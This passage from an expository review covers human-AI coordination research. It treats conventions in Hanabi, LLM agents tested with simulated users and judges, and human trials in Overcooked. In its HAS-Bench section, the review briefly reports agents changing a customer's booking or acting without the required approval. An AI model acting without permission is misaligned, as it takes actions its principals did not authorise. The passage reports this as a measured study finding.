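Relabelling the colours, as Other-Play does, does not prevent every code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. Ranks are not interchangeable, since each colour has three 1s but only one 5, so Other-Play does not prevent codes based on ranks. It also requires designers to know a game's symmetries in advance.

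Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, keeping their points even if they ran out of lives. The self-play agent scored much lower with people than in cross-play, where it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

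### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. By Bayes' rule, a player who receives a hint should judge each possible hand by

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) · P(hint | hand).

P(hint | hand) is the probability that the partner would give this hint if the player held that hand. It depends on the partner's policy, so hints can take on meanings private to the two players. Off-Belief Learning calculates it as if the partner had followed a fixed reference policy, which at first acts at random. A random player doesn't choose hints for a reason, so the agent learns only what a hint literally reveals, including negative information. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a player who learns that the second and fourth cards are red also learns that the others are not.

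*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of a small game that shows the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also stop the game for 1 point.

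In self-play, Alice and Bob agree that turning a light on means cat, or that it means dog, and earn 10 points. Partners with opposite codes lose 10. In Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess is then worth 0 points on average, so he ends the game for 1 point instead. Alice does better by showing him the animal. This deducts 3 points from the 10 for a correct guess, leaving 7 with any partner who guesses the animal he sees.

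Suppose a player learns at the start of a Hanabi game that one of their cards is red. Read literally, the hint gives only about a three in ten chance that the card is a 1 and therefore playable. If the hint had named the rank 1 instead, the card would certainly be playable. An agent trained to read hints literally mostly plays cards when the hints' literal meaning gives it good reason to, but it quickly runs out of hint tokens because Hanabi doesn't provide enough for this style.

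Training therefore continues in levels. The first agent becomes the reference policy for a second, the second for a third, and so on. The first agent tends to give hints that are likely to reveal a playable card, so the second can infer that a hinted card is probably playable, much as a person would. Because each level's conventions build on the level below, separate training runs tend to arrive at the same ones. The original level-4 agents averaged 24.10 points with copies of themselves and 23.76 with agents from other training runs.

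### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues later found that ordinary self-play can do even better with one changed setting. Many training programs give agents a small bonus for entropy, which means spreading their choices evenly across actions. Raising the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. After training, the agents took the action to which they assigned the highest probability.

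A simple game helps to explain this. Each player chooses A, B or a safe option. Two As or two Bs earn 2 points, an A with a B loses 2, and any pair that includes the safe option earns 1. If the partner chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, choosing A beats the safe option only when p is more than three times q. A strong entropy bonus keeps p and q close, so the safe option remains the best choice and players don't settle on A or B. Forkel and colleagues proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training always ends in the same policy, wherever it starts.

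This policy isn't always good. If showing Bob the animal loses 8 points instead of 3, the best strategy without a code still earns 2 points, but Alice learns to stop the game for 1 point because the bonus makes Bob too unreliable. In Hanabi, the method works almost perfectly between agents trained the same way, but their conventions aren't necessarily familiar to people.

### The 2025 challenge

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues tests how well agents play with human proxies, which are agents trained on records of games between people. The proxies are hidden, and the test games run over the internet so that nobody can train with them. Entrants register an experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. They may use 3,079 published human games, a small part of the records used to train the proxies.

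The table gives the first results. "Human-regularised self-play" is the method that produced the proxies, here applied to the published games alone.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
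| Human-regularised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |

Lost games count as zero, which explains the large gaps between means and medians. With two players, Other-Play had a median of 19 but a mean of 13.91. If the games it didn't lose averaged about 19 points, roughly a quarter of its games must have ended at zero. A median of zero means the team lost at least half its games.

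Off-Belief Learning won the two-player test without any human data. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of it, so it was absent from the three-player test. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025 with no special training for Hanabi, came first in that test. It led human-regularised self-play by 0.59 points but played only 100 games. With so many scores at zero, an average over 100 games can easily be off by a point, so the lead may be due to chance.

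The ranking also reflects how well each method was implemented. Its developers supplied the Off-Belief Learning agent already trained, and it had a memory of the game, which the Other-Play and self-play agents lacked. Fictitious Co-Play used a population of 36 agents, with four checkpoints of each, but Dizdarević and colleagues could train only one final agent.

### Why a small set of human games helped so little

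The clone and the methods built on it learned from 1,000 games for each team size, about 1% of the two-player records. The two-player clone predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for one trained on all the records. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a best response to a full-data clone. It scored 22.59 with the two-player proxies, close to the 22.76 that the proxies score among themselves, though this somewhat overstates the method's performance because the proxies started out as full-data clones. With three players, using the full records raised the best response's score from 11.89 to 18.80. The main obstacle was therefore the amount of data rather than practising with a clone.

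Predicting human moves is also different from playing well with people. The challenge's optional second part scores agents on the probability they give to the moves people made. Among the agents in the table that took this part, the small-data clone predicted best in both team sizes but had the lowest score in play. It usually picks a plausible move, but a few bad ones are enough to lose a game. With two players, the best response to the clone matched only a quarter of human moves but scored 19.41.

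### Language models as players

DeepSeek-R1's result is weak evidence about current language models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 17 models, each playing in teams of two to five copies of itself. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models trained to reason step by step before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10.

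These scores are higher than they would be in the challenge, because teams kept their points when they ran out of lives. Results also vary with the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games here, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench.

The models' scores depended a lot on how they received information. In one version, the game software listed what each card could still be. In another, the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and its smaller o4-mini about 3.7 points lower. Some of the models' weakness therefore came from difficulty keeping track of the game rather than difficulty understanding a partner.

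Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of Grok-3-mini, a model from xAI, averaged 14.9. Teams of o4-minis with one Grok-3-mini scored in between, whereas mixed teams of self-play agents often score very poorly. This is probably because the two models had never practised together and so hadn't developed private conventions that mixing would disrupt. However, the test covered only one pair of models and no human players.

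### Programs that follow human conventions

By late 2026, language models that wrote a Hanabi program in advance did much better than earlier models that chose each move. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, models wrote programs that they could test only in self-play, as they had for Overcooked. Some models also received a description of Level 1 of the H-Group conventions, the beginners' part of the system used by the players on whom the human proxies are based.

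The researchers tested the programs with the two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which Hanabi enthusiasts wrote to follow the H-Group conventions. Lost games again counted as zero.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
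| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, told the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 leaderboard. Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 here and 21.04 on the leaderboard, and the proxies averaged 23.80 here when paired with themselves, about a point more than in the challenge.

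Cross-play scores predict success with human-like partners poorly. High-entropy self-play has the best cross-play score in the table but the worst score with the proxies. Level-6 Off-Belief Learning beats level 4 in cross-play but scores almost 5 points lower with the proxies. A good cross-play score shows that a method leads to the same conventions in every training run, but people may use different conventions.

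Off-Belief Learning's level-4 agents also did far worse with the Will-Hanabi bot than with the proxies. The proxies remember the game so far, and Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this lets them account for a partner with different conventions. The proxies may be more forgiving than a bot that follows its rules strictly, so a good score with them doesn't prove that an agent understands the H-Group conventions.

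Telling the models the conventions helped greatly with the Will-Hanabi bot but made no clear difference with the proxies, possibly because the people whose play the proxies imitate also use techniques beyond Level 1. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model in the Hanabi tests, wrote worse programs when given the conventions, and their score with the proxies fell from 4.88 points to 1.36.

The models that weren't given the conventions still knew something about them. Four models questioned about Level 1 earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling its rules and 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. So unlike Off-Belief Learning, these models drew on human knowledge of Hanabi.

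The programs still score lower with copies of themselves than trained networks do. The researchers suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for everything a long history of play implies. Their hybrid therefore trains a network in self-play but adds a penalty when it departs from the program:

loss = self-play loss − λ · E[log π(a_program | h)],

where a_program is the action the program would take after history h, π is the network's policy, and λ is 0.2. The self-play part is the high-entropy method, which scored 11.64 with the proxies on its own. With Astra's program as a guide it scored 21.75, the highest in the study, and it used no records of human games. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the hybrid even did slightly better than the bot does with its own copies (21.97 against 21.05).

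The programs also learned the finesse, a move in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card first. In three-player games, Astra's programs completed it in 32% of the situations that allowed it when the model was given the conventions, and never without them. The hybrid completed it in 45%, close to the Will-Hanabi bot's 48%. The study tested teams of three to five players only with that bot, not with the three-player human proxies, so it does not show whether the hybrid would beat DeepSeek-R1's score of 14.62 with those proxies.

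## How are language-model agents tested with simulated people?

Researchers usually test language-model agents with a second language model that plays the person. Its written instructions describe the person's goal, what the person knows and sometimes a personality. The simulated person has to converse as well as act, because the agent can write messages and its partner can answer, ask questions or complain. By contrast, cooks in Overcooked cannot talk, and Hanabi players can exchange only a few kinds of hint.

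Such partners are easy to make, because a new paragraph of instructions produces a new partner without training or records of play. But an instructed model relies on what it learned about people from text, whereas a clone learned from real people's moves, and nobody knows in advance how closely the instructed model will behave like people in a given task. The return also doesn't measure whether a person who can talk feels helped or ignored, so some benchmarks have another language model, the *judge*, rate how the agent treated its partner.

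### Players with personalities

*CollabBench* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses two games. In the household game, two players search a house for objects and take them where they belong, for example to set a table. The cooking game uses the five classic Overcooked kitchens and adds an action for sending messages.

The benchmark builds its simulated players in three steps:

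1. Written instructions set each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to low, medium or high. Several language models play with these instructions, and a program records their reasoning and actions.
2. The program cuts the records into short pieces and groups similar ones. A language model then describes each group as a player profile, which covers how the player thinks and what it tends to do.
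3. A model plays games under each profile, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese language model, looks for reasoning that doesn't fit the personality and actions that don't fit the reasoning. The most consistent profiles go on to a check by experts.

One resulting type, the "anxious doubter", keeps asking for confirmation and repeatedly picks things up and drops them. Another, the "independent loner", avoids messages and works alone.

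The filter in the third step selects for consistency, not realism. A real anxious person is sometimes decisive, but the filter would count that as a deviation, so it may favour caricatures. Even the gain in consistency is uncertain. After filtering, the pieces of play most similar to a given piece came from the same profile more often (55% of the time, up from 45%, in the household game). But pieces from one profile were no more alike than before, so the increase may only reflect having fewer other profiles to confuse them with.

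The personalities made the games harder. When DeepSeek-V3.1 played both the agent and its partner, adding them raised the number of steps in the household game by 9.3% and cut cooking scores by 23.1%. In Forced Coordination, for example, the agent covered the shared counter with onions and left no room for the dishes its anxious partner needed. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, since a hesitant partner slows any team down and *CollabBench* doesn't correct for this by dividing results by those of a best response.

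### Scoring helpfulness, trust and empathy

DeepSeek-V3.1 is also the judge. It reads the agent's reasoning, messages and actions in blocks of three steps and rates helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy separately. Each block starts with 5 points, and the judge deducts 1 to 3 for every fault, such as ignoring a request or being cold towards a frustrated partner. The score for the whole game is

5 − 0.8 · (average faults per block) − 0.8 · (points lost in the worst block) − silence penalty,

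with a minimum of 0. Suppose an agent commits one fault in every second block and loses 3 points in its worst. It scores 5 − 0.4 − 2.4 = 2.2, so one bad moment costs far more than all the faults counted together.

The silence penalty, of up to 2 points, applies when the agent sends messages in fewer than 15% of its steps. It is the same for every partner, so an agent can lose points for working quietly beside an independent loner, even though that player may want it to.

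The table averages the results over the two positions the agent can take in each game. Fewer steps are better in the household game.

| Agent | Household: steps | Helpfulness | Empathy | Cooking: points | Helpfulness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 136 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 137 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 125 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
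| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 86 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 68 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 101 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The ability to talk seems to have improved the teams' efficiency very little. A conventional planning program that cannot send messages needed 67 steps in the household game, and an agent trained with COLE averaged 135 points in the kitchens. COLE agents practise in these kitchens, which gives them an advantage over general-purpose language models. Still, neither game appears to need much conversation, so the efficiency scores are a weak test of conversation.

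The last row of the table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with the simulated players by reinforcement learning. The model received a reward for each game's efficiency, and small rewards during the game for sending messages and for behaviour that a judge rated well. Across both games, efficiency improved by an average of 19.5% and the three ratings by 24.4%. These percentages can make small changes look large, since helpfulness in the kitchens rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6 out of 5. The players used for training in the household game were also variations on profiles made for the test scenes, although the test excluded those particular profiles.

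When the researchers removed either the judge's rewards or the partners' personalities from training, the model still became faster but gradually stopped communicating. They also had 15 people play the household game with the untrained model, a version trained without the judge's rewards, and the fully trained version. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the untrained one. People rated the fully trained version highest for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the other trained version as efficient but cold. These ratings are encouraging because they came from people, but the group was small and averaged about 22 years old. The study also doesn't show whether a simulated anxious player behaves like an anxious person.

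### How much should the person do?

In *CollabBench*, the two players can do much the same things. Other benchmarks give the person a different role from the agent's, or let both sides change the same system, as when a support worker asks a customer to restart a router. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. In τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, a simulated user and an agent can act on the same system. Collaborative Gym lets the person and the agent act without taking turns. Collab-Overcooked, from 2025, puts language-model agents in a kitchen and measures how they take the initiative and adapt over time, but their partners are other agents.

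HAS-Bench adapts tasks from τ²-Bench and another benchmark, and varies how much the simulated person takes part. It defines five levels:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| A1 | The agent works alone |
| A2 | The agent works alone but asks for input at key points |
| A3 | The person and the agent work as equal partners |
| A4 | The person leads and the agent assists |
| A5 | The person does the work and calls on the agent when needed |

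The experiments cover levels A1, A3 and A4. At A3 and A4, GPT-4.1 simulates the person, who can clarify the task, give feedback on the agent's work, and approve or veto its actions. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest economy flights for the next day. Working alone, the agent kept the customer's business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, requested approval and booked correctly.

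The benchmark has 397 tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 completed them as the agent under test.

| Type of task | Tasks | Alone (A1) | Equal partners (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 94 | 34% | 43% |
| Telecom service | 100 | 2% | 9% |
| Airline service | 31 | 16% | 10% |
| Coding | 115 | 39% | 52% |
| Research | 30 | 13% | 67% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7% | 33% |

Partnership raised GPT-4.1's success rate by an average of 17 points across the six types. The average gain across all five models tested was 8 points, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing because it could not use the help. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

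The benchmark's design also favours partnership. Language-model reviewers were told to exclude any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without the person. In the service tasks, the customer also has information that the agent needs, so an agent working alone has to guess. The average gain therefore mainly confirms that capable agents can use a partner's help when they need it.

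The comparison of A3 with A4 is more informative. At A4, the simulated person gave relevant information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52% to 64% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research. With the extra information, the agent completed 27 tasks it had failed at A3, but failed 13 it had completed. Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify these 13 failures, seven as caused by information that came too early and six as caused by information that was redundant or distracting.

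The kind of help also mattered. In tasks where some actions need a person's approval, GPT-4.1 never acted without permission when the person could only approve or veto its actions. It acted without permission in 3% of these tasks when the person could also clarify and give feedback, and in about half when the person could only clarify or only give feedback. Clarification worked best when a requirement was hidden, and feedback worked best when the work needed repeated checking. In five of the six kinds of problem, one form of help alone worked better than all three together, although some of these differences were small.

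Wu and colleagues also tested three personalities for the simulated person in each type of task. The bargaining personalities included a collaborator and a hard bargainer, and GPT-4.1's success rate varied by 63 points across them. In the service tasks, it varied by less than 7 points. A benchmark's choice of personalities can affect an agent's score as much as the choice of partners does in Overcooked.

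### Simulated customers and real ones

These results all come from simulated people, except for the 15-person trial in *CollabBench*. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons with real users were still scarce. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons using τ-bench, the customer-service test that τ²-Bench developed from. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer, follows an airline's or a shop's rules, and changes bookings or orders in a database. A program checks whether the database ends in the correct state.

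In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and tested 31 models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The models' behaviour helps explain this. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite after a mistake, while real customers gave information gradually and sometimes complained. The table shows the share of messages from people and from GPT-4o that had each feature.

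| Feature of the message | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues calculate a similarity for each feature,

200 · min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. Equal rates give 100, while the rates for politeness in the table give about 48. Their overall index combines such similarities with how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match those of people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, whereas separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. The similarity formula uses only average rates, so a simulator whose customers were all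 equally polite could still get full marks for politeness.

Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following the role-play instructions, so a simulator that gives lower scores isn't necessarily more realistic.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) examines how results vary between simulators and between groups of people. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent in retail tasks varied from 67% to 76% when only the model playing the customer changed. The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of these tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%.

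With Americans, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time, which is close to the simulated result because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. In tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The first difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails five times in a row may have been unlucky, and would probably do a little better in new runs even with simulated customers. Bad luck is less likely to explain the second difference.

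The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A developer who tested the agent with only one simulated customer would miss the gaps between the two groups of speakers.

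Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers, but 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually the cause, for example by misunderstanding something or leaving out part of the request. Some of these mistakes may come from the experiment itself, because participants were playing a written role and could misread instructions that a real customer wouldn't have.

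Better instructions for the simulator may help, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the mismatch for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings, some of the simulator's behaviors became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Each study tested only one agent with people. The results show that a success rate measured with simulated customers can be off by 10 points or more, but not whether simulators would rank agents incorrectly.

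### One model as partner, agent and judge

A language model that rates cooperation may also disagree with people. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the conversations between real customers and the agent, along with the survey the customers had filled in. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than the customers did on how humanlike it was, by 55% of the scale's range, and on willingness to use it again. It rated task completion slightly lower.

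Checking the database is more objective than asking customers, but it doesn't measure how they felt about the service, so neither measure can fully replace the other. Of the conversations that failed the database check, customers considered 71% successful. Of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss a wrong entry. Later audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks.

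Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, point out that overall collaboration scores are subjective and shift when the judge model is updated. They prefer narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether one action made another possible. The list of faults in *CollabBench* comes closer to this, but whether a message sounds cold is still a matter of opinion.

A further risk arises when one model fills several roles. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the partner, the judge and one of the tested agents in CollabBench, and GPT-4.1 has the same three roles in HAS-Bench. Two copies of a model may interpret an ambiguous message alike, which would make cooperation too easy, as in self-play. A judge may give higher scores to messages written in its own style. And if the model is wrong about how anxious people behave, it may reproduce the error as the partner and approve it as the judge.

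Wu and colleagues tested part of this on 60 tasks by changing the model that played the person. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Alone | With GPT-4.1 | With GPT-4.1-mini | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 27% | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 22% | – | 12% | – |

Each agent did worst when its own model played the person, so the test gives no sign that copies of a model cooperate too easily with each other. But GPT-4.1's result depended heavily on the simulator, as it completed 16 tasks with one and 24 with another. GPT-4.1 was always the judge, so the test does not show whether a judge favours its own model. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of the tasks, but did not have them check whether the simulated users behaved like real ones.

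The ratings in *CollabBench* also don't show whether DeepSeek-V3.1 favours itself as a judge. In the kitchens, it rated itself higher than GPT-5.2 for empathy, although the two earned almost the same number of points. In the household game, it rated GPT-5.2 slightly higher. Judges from other model families, and preferably some people, would have to rate the same games to separate favouritism from a real difference in empathy.

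Models trained on similar text share some mistakes, so changing the model that simulates people cannot remove them. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators.

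## Do results with artificial partners predict results with people?

Tests with artificial partners usually predict which training methods will do badly with people, and often which one will do best. They are less reliable for ranking the methods in between and for predicting which agents people will like. The evidence comes from trials in which people played with agents that researchers had also tested with artificial partners.

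### Three trials in Overcooked

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a clone of human players. When paired with the human proxy, the agent trained with the clone scored far higher than the other two. When paired with people, it outscored both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the remaining two. Its overall lead over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

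The artificial test therefore identified the best agent correctly but exaggerated its lead. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt to their partner and the proxy can't. Adapting helps most with self-play agents, which behave most rigidly. After the trial, the researchers also improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not repeat the trial. The two sets of results therefore come from slightly different agents, which may also help explain the discrepancy.

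The result with people also depends on which games are counted. Participants knew that their partner was a program, and in many games they mostly watched it or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. The researchers removed 41 games, either for this reason or because the person did nothing or the game ended early. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants to make soup. But people do test new machines, and a proxy built from filtered records of cooperative play won't reproduce that behavior.

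Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people recruited through Prolific. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method in the study, in random order. The methods ranked largely as they had with the human proxy. People delivered the most soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents, and more with the agent that had practised with a clone than with the self-play agent. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or a little over three soups per game across all the agents.

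The proxy also correctly predicted the effect of a change to the training method. An agent trained without half-trained and untrained partners made less than half as many deliveries with the proxy, and it did much worse with people too (p < 0.001). Predicting such effects is more useful to a designer than predicting which agent does best overall, because most design decisions concern details of this kind.

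After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every other agent, but their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047), even though the difference in soups delivered was large. They also preferred the clone-trained agent to one from a population of 32 agents that had trained together (p = 0.003), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

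Recordings of the games suggest why people liked Fictitious Co-Play. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it was blocked less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

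The most recent of the three trials tested Cross-Environment Co-Play, which trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six methods. The new method had already ranked first on average across the five classic kitchens, both in cross-play and with human proxies, and it also earned the highest return with people. Participants rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least often in their way.

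This trial also tested whether what an agent learns about artificial partners carries over to people. The agent had learned to predict what would happen next while playing with programs, and it predicted people's movements better than chance. Zhang and colleagues have a method that infers a partner's stage of training from the agent's network, and they applied it to games with people. The people it classed as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The relationship was loose, but the agent had never practised with a person.

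The agents that do best with artificial partners do not always do best with people. The agents that Jha and colleagues trained in many kitchens beat E3T in cross-play but scored lower than E3T with people, even though people rated them higher. The cross-play ranking therefore differed from the ranking by score with people, though it happened to match the ranking by people's ratings.

### Ranking the same methods four times

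Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They recruited 152 people through a university and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. About half had played the original video game. Each person played one round with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and another in Counter Circuit, 14 rounds in total. The researchers randomised the order and identified the agents only by the colour of their hats.

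The published comparison ranks five methods by their results with people, with ZSC-Eval's partners, with a human proxy and with self-play agents. It measures agreement by Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's partners swapped the methods that people put second and third. Two methods are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

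The last column of the table is calculated from the same ranks but leaves out self-play.

| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement with people | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
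| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval's high correlations rest on only five methods, which can be ranked in 120 different orders. One of these matches the human order exactly, and four others differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours. A random order therefore has a 5 in 120 chance, about 4%, of reaching a correlation of 0.90. It has a 17.5% chance of reaching 0.60, the proxy's result in Counter Circuit.

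The test was easier than even this suggests. All eight rankings put self-play last, as researchers had expected since 2019. With self-play fixed in last place, the other four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, 4 of which reach 0.90, so a random order would reach it one time in six. Leaving self-play out of the rankings also shows that self-play agents were very poor test partners in Counter Circuit. In tests with them, COLE ranked first and HSP last among the other four methods, while in tests with people HSP ranked first and COLE last.

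ZSC-Eval's two results are harder to attribute to chance when taken together. With self-play fixed in last place, random rankings would have a 1 in 144 chance of doing this well in both kitchens. However, the evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than a human proxy comes only from Counter Circuit, where the proxy swapped HSP and MEP. The two methods gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring.

HSP's practice partners resemble ZSC-Eval's test partners, but the results showed little sign that ZSC-Eval favours HSP. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the proxy both ranked HSP one place higher than people did. In Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval ranked HSP the same as people did.

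Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between methods. Two methods one place apart may differ by half a soup or by five, and a second group of people might well reverse their order if the gap is small. Splitting the 145 participants at random into two groups would show how well people's rankings agree with each other. If the two groups' rankings agreed at only 0.90, rankings from artificial partners could not be expected to match people's more closely than that.

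### Scores and opinions in Hanabi

In the kitchen trial of Wang and colleagues, people also ranked the agents by how well they cooperated, and these rankings generally agreed with the scores. Scores and opinions are less closely related in Hanabi, where a 2021 study of learned and rule-based teammates found that people don't necessarily prefer an agent that helps the team score more. People rated an Other-Play agent poorly even though it scored well with other AI agents, which left open whether they would prefer any learned agent to a rule-based one.

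*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent counted as practice. After each set of four, participants rated the teamwork, their trust in the agent, its predictability and how well the two players understood each other. Six answers made up a teamwork rating of up to 35 points.

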